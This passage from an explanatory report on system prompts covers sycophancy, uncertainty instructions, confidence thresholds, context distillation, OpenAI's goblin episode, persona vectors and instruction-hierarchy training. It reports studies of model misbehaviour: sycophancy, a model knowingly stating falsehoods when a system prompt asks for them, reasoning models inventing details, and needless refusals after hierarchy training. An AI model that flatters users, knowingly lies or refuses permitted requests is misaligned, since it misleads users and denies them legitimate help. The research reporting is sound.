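Shi and colleagues compared eight system prompts on two models and found that prompts could raise or lower scores. With the earlier study's warm prompt, GPT-4o mini's trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because its detail led the model to work through the problems. It also lowered Llama's medical reasoning score from 43.4% to 21.7%. A bicycle shop that switches to a warmer prompt could therefore get more accurate arithmetic but less reliable safety advice from the same model.

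Specifying when warmth is appropriate can limit the damage. Of the eight prompts tested on GPT-4o mini, one that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones gave the best trivia score, and its arithmetic score was within about one point of the plainest prompt's. Microsoft's advice to designers similarly separates a product's constant behaviour from adjustments for particular situations. But none of the eight prompts eliminated sycophancy. Even with the best one, GPT-4o mini sided with the user in 89.0% of the test cases and Llama in 77.2%.

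Newer models respond much better to instructions of this kind. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in 500 invented situations. In each, another language model played a user who sent five messages and pressed for a particular answer, for example by insisting or describing their distress. A third model judged whether the chatbot had given in or flattered the user, and whether it had ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared ("coldness" in the table). The table shows how often two of the chatbots failed in each way.

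| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: coldness | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: coldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

A prompt that put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also made all of them colder, five of them significantly. The remaining sycophancy was nearly always mild, while about half of the cold replies were serious failures. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have considered the prompt a clear improvement. Testing with single questions would also be misleading, because 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the chatbot's first reply.

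The third prompt kept the rules about holding a position under pressure, but also asked the chatbot to show proportionate warmth and acknowledge what users shared about themselves. In the four models Pulipaka and colleagues tested, it cut sycophancy by roughly half or more without making the replies colder. They tuned the prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it would probably do less well on other tests. Putting accuracy first reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 percentage points in all four models, so a developer who also wants warmth has to accept some extra agreement with users who are wrong.

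## How prompts tell a chatbot to handle uncertainty

A prompt that makes a chatbot more direct may stop it agreeing with mistaken users, but it doesn't supply facts the model lacks. Many system prompts therefore include instructions for questions the model may be unable to answer. The bicycle shop's prompt ends with such an instruction. If the chatbot is not sure an item is in stock, it should say so and ask the customer to phone.

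A developer can ask a chatbot to handle uncertainty in three ways. "If you don't know, say so" tells the model to admit ignorance without offering a guess. "Tell the customer how sure you are" tells it to give its guess with a degree of confidence, either in words such as "probably" or as a percentage. "Check the stock list before you answer" tells it to look up the answer, which works only if the developer has connected the model to the list.

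Only the look-up gives the model new information. The other two instructions affect only how the model reports what it already has.

Models can also respond to the same uncertainty in different ways. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models to choose among four answers and state their confidence. Recent models from Anthropic and Google almost never declined to answer, and instead expressed doubt by stating lower confidence. Some OpenAI and older Google models declined more often, but mostly because they would not reproduce copyrighted text. A developer who counted only refusals would learn little about how uncertain these models were.

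### Two rules in the Opus 5 prompt

Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, so Anthropic's prompt gives Claude the current date and tells it to answer "the way a highly informed individual in May 2026 would" when talking to someone today.

Suppose a user says in November that a minister resigned in August, and the model's training data end before then. The model can't tell from that data whether the claim is true, so Anthropic tells Claude neither to confirm nor to deny such claims unless it can check them with a search. If the user asks who holds the office, Claude should name the last holder it knows of, say that this may be out of date and suggest a web search.

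The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is an exception, because Anthropic confirms it in a notice in the prompt. A user's claim is also in the context, but the user may be mistaken or testing the chatbot.

To apply the cutoff rule, Claude still has to judge which facts could have changed since May, and it should mention the cutoff only when relevant. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic asks for brief caveats, presumably because users would stop reading a warning that came with every answer.

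The rule against giving children's doses from memory leaves Claude much less to judge, because it applies however confident Claude is. Claude should check the label it finds against an official copy, for example on DailyMed, a US government website. If it finds no label, it should refer the user to the dosing chart on the product, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The rule does not cover healthcare professionals who ask as part of their work.

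If Claude may only give an infant's dose that it has found on a label, it will sometimes withhold a correct one, since the doses of common medicines probably appear many times in its training data. Anthropic's reason for the rule is that a small error can seriously harm an infant. The rule is also easier to check, because a reviewer can see whether Claude found a label and whether the dose matches it, but not whether Claude was "certain" of a dose it recalled.

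### Setting a confidence threshold

A developer can specify how sure the model has to be if "if you are not sure" is too vague and a complete ban is too strict. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose such a rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for the tests that companies use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Search doesn't remove this incentive, because a model can still guess when it finds nothing.

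Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a threshold t in the prompt or system message, along with the scoring. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so the expected score is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. (The paper gives the penalty as 2 in one place, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

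A developer can set a higher threshold for questions where a mistake would be more harmful. The bicycle shop might choose 0.5 for questions about helmet colours and 0.9 for questions about whether a cracked frame is safe to ride.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is about right. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, but only 60 are correct. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers every question, and its confidence implies a score of 60 points. But it gains 60 points for the correct answers and loses 120 for the 40 wrong ones, for a score of −60. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher. An underconfident model withholds answers that would have earned points.

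A developer can raise the threshold to correct for a model that always overstates its confidence by the same amount, but this doesn't help if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, nearly always stated a confidence either near 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four answers, or between 80% and 100%. Thresholds of 50% and 75% would therefore select almost the same answers. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was clearly more confident when it was right.

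### Do models act on their own confidence?

A model can report low confidence and still answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that the penalty for a wrong answer was a set number of points, from 0.1 to 100. With a 100-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence, but the models declined to answer hardly more often than they did with a 0.1-point penalty. Adding an instruction to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

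On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many disciplines, GPT-5 mini's decisions about whether to answer matched its own stated confidence only 26% of the time when the penalty for an error was 10 points or more. Wang and colleagues then used software to withhold any answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold, which improved the scores of all ten models in the comparison. GPT-5 mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten scores remained below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

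A later study in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), found that models responded more to the instructions. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions, and all four declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. But they were still overconfident, and all four again scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

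The studies may disagree about how far models adjust because they used different models and questions. They also described the scoring differently, with the Nature study offering partial credit for declining and Wang and colleagues announcing a penalty for mistakes. A small check in the Nature study suggested that this difference mattered little, but *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it had a large effect on GPT-5 mini. Raising the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 left the share of attempted answers that were wrong at about 42%, while raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 points to 40 reduced it to about 29%.

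A model that maximised its score would never answer under that last scheme, since a correct answer earned only 1 point. GPT-5 mini still answered about two thirds of the questions it would have got right. The announced points seem to make the model more cautious in general, but it does not appear to calculate with them. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" should therefore not assume that nine out of ten answers will be correct.

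### Fewer errors, fewer answers

Zong and colleagues also compared simpler instructions, using answerable questions about both well-known and obscure facts. Whenever a model declined to answer, they made it give its best guess to see how many correct answers it had withheld. In the table, "Told to admit ignorance" means the model was instructed to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The combined prompt, I-CALM, includes a request for a confidence score, the points for each outcome and five principles, such as always telling the truth.

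| Model and prompt | Questions answered | Wrong answers among those given | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no instruction | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to admit ignorance | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, combined prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no instruction | 99.9% | 44.4% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to admit ignorance | 70.4% | 32.5% | 83.6% |
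| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, combined prompt | 70.6% | 32.2% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, no instruction | 96.3% | 68.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, told to admit ignorance | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, combined prompt | 44.7% | 51.5% | 80.5% |

The same short instruction made Gemini somewhat more careful and made Llama stop answering almost entirely. With no instruction, GPT-5 mini gave about 52 wrong answers and 45 right ones per 100 questions. The combined prompt removed 32 of the wrong answers but also 9 right ones, which most developers would accept. Telling it only to admit ignorance removed 14 more wrong answers than the combined prompt did, but also 14 more right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

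Asking GPT-5 mini for a confidence score made it answer more questions. Without that part of the combined prompt, it answered only 25% of them. This may be because a model can give a doubtful answer a low score instead of withholding it.

The combined prompt also improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Zong and colleagues compared the prompt with a simpler method that used the models' confidence scores to withhold the least certain answers. Among the answers the models gave, the prompt reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.20 to 0.15 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.33 to 0.31 for Gemini and from 0.56 to 0.50 for Llama, whose stated confidence remained unreliable. For GPT-5 mini, the simpler method was slightly better at choosing which answers to withhold,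 since 32.3% of the answers given were wrong when the model gave the same number under both methods.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports much better results for a system prompt that told models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Unsupported answers fell from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o, from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o mini and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the test had only 50 questions, and models were supposed to abstain on 40 of them because the supplied text lacked the answer, was contradictory or was missing. Most chatbots get a higher share of answerable questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions, a sample so small that the true rate of such refusals could be much higher or lower.

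A model can probably detect that a text lacks the answer more easily than it can detect a gap in its own knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested both kinds of problem, along with questions based on false assumptions and questions with no agreed answer. A system prompt that described when not to answer made models abstain more often where they should, without significantly increasing needless abstention. According to the paper, though, a prompt probably can't fix the underlying weakness. Models trained to reason abstained less often than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing details. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts that their final answers left out.

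The effect of a prompt also depends on how often the model declines to answer without one. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, but Llama declined more often and gave false answers to 30%, compared with 59% for Gemma. GPT-5 mini declined to answer about half of the questions in that test and 63% in the Nature study, but only about 3% in the test by Zong and colleagues. Adding "say if you don't know" might help in the test by Zong and colleagues but make the chatbot nearly useless in the other two.

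In the Nature study, GPT-5 mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong with no instruction. When told to always give its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was correct, so most of the answers the model had been withholding were wrong. A developer who writes "always give the customer an answer" may get the same effect without intending it.

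Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a company report on the new models, shows a smaller shift of this kind between model versions. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, which subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones, was 0.57, about the same as Mythos 5's. This scoring corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering. If each incorrect answer had subtracted 3 points, the extra answers would probably have lowered the score.

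Developers can also use random sampling to detect uncertainty. In the Nature study, each model answered every question twice, and the software withheld the answer if the model judged its two replies inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while correct answers fell only from 49% to 42%. The check requires three model calls instead of one, and it cannot catch a mistake the model makes every time. Hintsanen used a similar check on questions where two supplied sources disagreed. GPT-4o tended to answer from the same source each time, so its replies agreed and the check missed 70% of the cases. The instruction in the system prompt caught all of them with GPT-4o mini.

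### Prompts that ask for false claims

A system prompt can also make a model overstate its confidence or state something it has identified as false. Anthropic measures this with a test called MASK. The model first states what it believes about a question, without pressure. A system prompt or user then pushes it to say something else, and the test measures how often it contradicts that belief.

On 904 of these prompts, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was honest less often than other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. The decline came from its greater willingness to make false claims when a system prompt steered it that way, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning showed that it recognised these claims as false but went along because the system prompt called for them and it considered them "low-harm".

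In about 4,100 automated investigations of its behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models. It less often invented the contents of files or messages, or claimed to have finished a task when it hadn't. The problem is therefore narrower than a general decline in honesty, but it matters to anyone using a chatbot whose prompt they can't see. Fable 5.1, which the public can use, is the same model with extra safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so it would probably behave similarly.

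This obedience is sometimes useful. A game developer may want a character who believes that aliens built the pyramids, and players will understand that the character is fictional. On a history website, the same claim would mislead people. Models usually give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, so a user who asks the chatbot to be truthful may not override the prompt.

MASK covers only claims that contradict something the model believes. If the bicycle shop's prompt wrongly states that a helmet has passed a new safety test, the model will probably repeat the claim to customers, because it has no prior belief about that helmet. An instruction to admit uncertainty is unlikely to help, because the false statement gives the model a reason to be sure.

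## How training and the system prompt divide the work

The bicycle shop's three-sentence prompt determines only a small part of what its chatbot does. The chatbot writes grammatical English and refuses when someone asks how to cut through another person's lock, though the shop never told it to do either. The company that trained the model built these habits into its weights, the billions of numbers the model uses to calculate its probabilities. The model uses the same weights in every conversation, even though each developer supplies a different prompt.

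### What goes into the weights and what goes into the prompt

*Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its general-purpose models to have. Anthropic uses it in training and wants all its other guidance to be consistent with it. The Opus 5 system prompt also describes Claude's character and adds details that training had not settled, such as which helpline to recommend and which three words to avoid.

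One reason to train a habit into a model is to avoid processing instructions for it in every conversation. Training is expensive, but the company pays for it only once. Askell and colleagues pointed out that a prompt takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and uses memory and computing time. This hardly matters for a three-sentence prompt, but the Opus 5 prompt probably exceeds 5,000 tokens. At that length, it would add over five billion tokens of input across a million one-reply conversations, although caching avoids much of the repeated work.

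Editing the system prompt is much faster than retraining the model, and retraining may also alter other behaviour. Anthropic, for example, could add its notice about the suspended models to the prompt at once. Information that changes often, such as the date or the shop's stock of helmets, therefore belongs in the prompt or in a tool.

A trained habit is more reliable than a prompted one in that it remains when a developer leaves the system prompt blank or forgets to resend it. However, a company can't check what a model has learned by looking through its weights, whereas anyone with access to a prompt can read its instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

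The bicycle shop rents its model, and a law firm may rent the same one. If the company that trains the model gave it a cheerful mechanic's manner, the law firm would have to write a prompt to remove it. The trained persona therefore has to suit nearly everyone, and each business adapts it with a prompt. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a similar division at OpenAI. The company sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

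### Training a model to act as if a prompt were there

A company can also write a persona as a prompt first, then train the model to behave the same way without the prompt. Askell and colleagues used this method, called context distillation, in 2021 with their prompt of 14 invented conversations.

Training the model on the prompt's own text is not enough. A model trained on the shop's three sentences would mostly become more likely to write instructions for bicycle shops. Askell and colleagues' prompt consisted of sample conversations, which makes direct training more sensible, but training on so little text can easily damage a model's other abilities.

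In context distillation, one copy of the model receives the prompt and another copy does not. Training adjusts the second copy until its probabilities match those of the first. Askell and colleagues minimise this quantity:

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt, X is the text that follows and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a list of options with probabilities pᵢ in the first distribution and qᵢ in the second, it is

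D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The table applies it to the four invented styles of reply to the helmet question.

| Style of reply | With the prompt | No prompt, before training | No prompt, partway through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer with buying advice | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| List of helmets | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Bare yes or no | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
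| Short, friendly, suggests phoning if unsure | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Divergence from the prompted replies, in bits | 0 | 2.54 | 0.42 |

Distillation copies the whole prompted distribution, including its randomness and any mistakes the prompt causes. Even if training brings the divergence to zero, the replies will vary as much as they did with the prompt.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended the method to reasoning. The prompted copy, or teacher, works through a problem step by step before answering. The other copy, the student, learns to give the final answer directly. Both start as the same model, so everything the student learns comes from the differences in their inputs and outputs. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) reports that other researchers distilled short prompts that define a persona for a conversation.

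A student model trained only on the teacher's replies isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) addresses this by having the student write replies and comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to that text. The experiments distilled two system prompts, one for medical exam questions and one for recognising hateful posts, into small open models. On 500 held-out questions per task, the new method was consistently more accurate than training on the teacher's replies. It also scored higher on a separate test of following instructions, which suggests that it did less harm to abilities unrelated to the prompt.

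Distillation isn't always worth doing. Askell and colleagues found that its advantage over training directly on the prompt became much smaller when they also gave the trained model a short prompt. Distillation also makes a persona harder to inspect. If a company distilled the Opus 5 rules on wellbeing into the weights and deleted them from the prompt, a published or leaked prompt would not show that the company had written them.

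### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

A persona can also move from a prompt into the weights without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces one such case to a personality preset.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked its replies for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, since a single "little goblin" in a metaphor is harmless.

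With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI noticed that many of them appeared in replies to users who had selected the "Nerdy" preset. Its system prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and asked the model to undercut pretension with playful language. The passages OpenAI quotes don't mention goblins. Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other replies.

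A playful prompt could explain some of this concentration, but not why mentions of the creatures became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that training was the cause. Models learn to follow a preset partly through reinforcement learning, in which software scores their replies and training makes high-scoring kinds of replies more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies to the same task that did and didn't contain "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score replies with either word higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

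OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the prompt. The company also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data it had used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5, the stage in which a model learns from example replies. Some of those examples came from earlier models, so a model that picked up the habit could pass it on to its successor, which would then produce more examples of it.

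OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy preset, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the preset.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the habit is good but incomplete. The audit shows which replies the reward favoured, and the habit also rose without the prompt, which is hard to explain if the model had only learned to obey the preset. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. OpenAI does not report such a test and concludes only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

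### What a line in the prompt could repair

OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. Retraining would have taken too long, so the company added a line to Codex's prompt that bars the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the line there twice.

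The line makes those words less likely wherever Codex supplies it, but it doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who want the model to mention the creatures again. Other products built on GPT-5.5 don't include the line unless their developers add a similar one. Gizmodo describes chat logs from a Google employee, Barron Roth, whose agents ran on GPT-5.5 in a different program. At least one of them used "goblin" several times in a day, apparently where a person would write "thingy".

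The ban also covers much more than the original fault. A model that follows the line strictly might avoid the phrase "rubber duck debugging", a common programmers' term for explaining a problem aloud to a toy duck. OpenAI probably needed the broad wording because a model that couldn't write "goblin" might have switched to another animal. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the line worked.

The line was still a sensible temporary fix. It took one sentence and reached every Codex user who ran the updated prompt, while OpenAI dealt with the cause elsewhere. But a prompt cannot remove bad examples from the next model's training data. If OpenAI had stopped at the prompt, the next model might well have needed the same line, perhaps with a longer list of animals.

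### Why some training spreads and some does not

The goblins spread further than anyone wanted. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes nearly the opposite problem at Anthropic. Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its makers intend, often generalises poorly, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

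The two accounts are easier to reconcile if mentions of goblins rose by a similar proportion everywhere, but from very different starting points. Suppose 1 in 100 Nerdy replies mentioned a goblin, along with 1 in 7,800 other replies, which gives the ratio of 78. If training tripled both rates, they would become 3 in 100 and 1 in 2,600. The habit would have spread beyond the preset, but most people who never chose Nerdy would still go a long time without seeing a goblin.

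People also judge the two kinds of training by different standards. An unwanted word is a problem even if it appears in only a small fraction of replies, because millions of people use the product. A company that trains a model to be honest wants honesty in nearly every reply, including during long coding tasks that look nothing like the training examples. If the training worked in nine contexts out of ten, the company would still consider it too narrow.

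A goblin fits into almost any metaphor, and OpenAI's training doesn't seem to have discouraged goblins when the Nerdy prompt was absent. Honesty is harder to carry over, because the model has to recognise when a situation calls for it, and other rewards may discourage it. For example, rewarding a model for finishing programming tasks could make it less willing to admit that it failed.

The content of the training matters too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, May 2026) tested this on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits. Training on documents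 about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs helped as well.

So a company that wants a chatbot to show a trait in many situations may do better to train it on the reasons for the trait than on examples of the one situation it plans to test. A system prompt can also include reasons, as the Opus 5 prompt does, but a developer has to send them again with every request.

### Persona vectors

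OpenAI found the goblin references in its models' replies by counting words. This works for an unusual word, but a model's character may change without any one word becoming more common. Lindsey's team now puts more effort into looking inside models, partly because newer ones can solve more of a problem without writing out their reasoning.

Persona vectors are one tool for this. They come from work by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, and they depend on system prompts from the start. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of how models write and grade short answers, explains the procedure. For each of seven traits, it uses system prompts that encourage the trait and others that encourage its opposite, with five versions of each. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of prompt. The software records the model's internal activity while it produces the answers, averages it for each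 side and subtracts:

v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity with its opposite)

To simplify, suppose a layer's activity consisted of only two numbers. If the average is (3, 1) under warm prompts and (1, 2) under cold ones, the warmth vector is the difference, (2, −1). Adding half of it to the cold average gives (2, 1.5), midway between the two averages. Real models use thousands of numbers per layer. The study applied its vectors about halfway through each model's layers, where earlier work had found such vectors most effective.

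A researcher can strengthen the trait by adding the vector while the model is producing a reply, or weaken it by subtracting the vector. Neither requires a prompt or retraining. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions used by psychologists, which researchers can combine to adjust several traits at once.

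Narrow training can change a model's character. A model that learns to write insecure code, for example, may start to behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code. The most important finding about how prompts relate to training is that the vectors researchers obtained by prompting a model for a trait also predicted these personality changes (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026). Adding the vector for an "evil" trait made a model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour.

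This supports the idea that prompts and training work partly through the same mechanisms. The steering results are stronger evidence than the correlation, because they show that changing the activity changes the behaviour. In the two-number example, training that moved the model's unprompted activity from (2, 1.5) to (3, 1) would have shifted it along the warmth vector, just as a warm prompt does, but the shift from training would remain without a prompt.

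*Where is the Mind?* also suggests why some training affects behaviour beyond its examples. A single direction may give access to a wide range of behaviour that the model has already learned, so training can move the model along that direction more easily than it can teach one narrow skill. Without such a direction, the effects of training might stay confined to cases like its examples. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that the goblins spread this way.

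The overlap probably doesn't extend to everything in a prompt. For example, a sentence saying that blue helmets are out of stock supplies a fact that corresponds to no personality trait. A vector may also capture things that merely accompany a trait. If warm replies are usually longer than cold ones, the "warmth" vector could partly represent length. The bicycle shop could not use the method because it requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent out models do not normally provide.

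### What OpenAI's new Model Spec leaves to prompts

OpenAI moved from detailed instructions towards general principles on 29 October 2026, when it published a new version of the Model Spec. An earlier version had a section called "Be approachable", which described a warm, empathetic and helpful default style, and another on formatting, according to OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*. The new version replaces most of the detailed style guidance with five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

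OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take on more consequential work, they will meet situations that their instructions don't address, and they will need to understand what people want in order to judge well. A list of style rules is little help in those situations. But OpenAI does not want models to go too far in interpreting what people want. If someone asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret sending it, but it should not decide for them that they don't really want to send it.

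Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the Spec and found that OpenAI had removed whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. He considers this a mistake because he sees these traits as parts of a character, not matters of taste. He also thinks the gap between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character has widened. His objection to the document seems fair. If traits share directions inside a model, as the work on persona vectors suggests, curiosity may affect more than the tone of a reply. But he compared only the text, and removing a section from the Spec does not remove the trait from a model.

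Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the remaining rules are defaults that developers and users can change. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the update, adds that style should now depend more on users' preferences. A new section explains how a model should use past conversations and stored memories as evidence of those preferences.

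This could make replies vary more across customers. In the formula p(y | s, x), everything the software adds from a user's history becomes part of the context, so two people who ask the same question under the same system prompt may get different styles by design. That suits a personal assistant, but a business that wants every customer to get the same three-sentence answer now has more reason to specify length, tone and format in its prompt, because it can rely less on a published default.

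Developers still need the system prompt for information a model can't work out by good judgement, such as the shop's phone number or its returns policy. They also should not assume that the model already has good judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and it is still testing training methods to teach the new values. Until those methods work, a developer who wants to replace a page of detailed rules with "use good judgement" should first compare the replies under both prompts.

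## Whether the model keeps to its system prompt

Two ordinary situations make a chatbot more likely to break the rules in its system prompt. A customer may ask the bicycle shop's chatbot for something the shop has ruled out, such as a ten-sentence answer, or the conversation may run so long that the shop's three sentences become a tiny part of the text the model receives.

### Training a model to rank instructions

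In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models often gave a developer's text no more weight than text from users or websites. They proposed a ranking in which system messages come first, then user messages, then text from tools such as web search. OpenAI has since added developer messages between system messages and user messages.

The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. Suppose a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars. It should speak Spanish if a user asks, because it can sell cars in Spanish, but it should not become a gardening helper if the user tells it to. Wallace and colleagues also count unrelated requests, such as explaining a physics equation, as conflicts, which some developers would find too strict.

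Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule with sets. Let B₀ be all possible replies and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, starting with the highest-ranking role. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any replies remain, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The shop's prompt allows only friendly replies of up to three sentences. If a customer asks for Spanish, the model can still give a short, friendly reply in Spanish. If the customer asks for ten sentences, no reply can satisfy both the shop and the customer, so the model should keep to the three-sentence limit. If the customer asks for ten sentences in Spanish, the formula, taken literally, drops both requests because it treats everything the customer asks for as one set. In their explanation, Guo and colleagues say more sensibly that the model should ignore only the instructions that conflict.

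Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts in different messages and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. This method is related to context distillation, in which a model learns to act on text that is missing from its prompt, except that here it learns to ignore text that is present.

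The training worked much better than describing the ranking in the system message. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a later test in which such a description also helped little. The main drawback of the training was that the model refused some requests needlessly. It followed compatible instructions almost as well as before on most tests, but did worse on two sets of harmless requests designed to look suspicious.

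Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, use reinforcement learning. They keep the tasks easy, such as including a certain word or replying in JSON, so that a failure means the model put the wrong instruction first rather than that it lacked the skill. Easy tasks also let a program check each reply. Another model writes the conflicting messages and makes them harder as training goes on. Some tasks contain no conflict, and refusing one of these counts as a failure.

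In a separate test after this training, GPT-5 mini correctly handled 95% of conflicts between system and user instructions, up from 84%, and 95% of those between developer and user, up from 83%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86%, and its scores in science and mathematics held steady. But users may like the trained model slightly less, since its win rate against an older model, o1, on typical ChatGPT requests fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for the style users prefer fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

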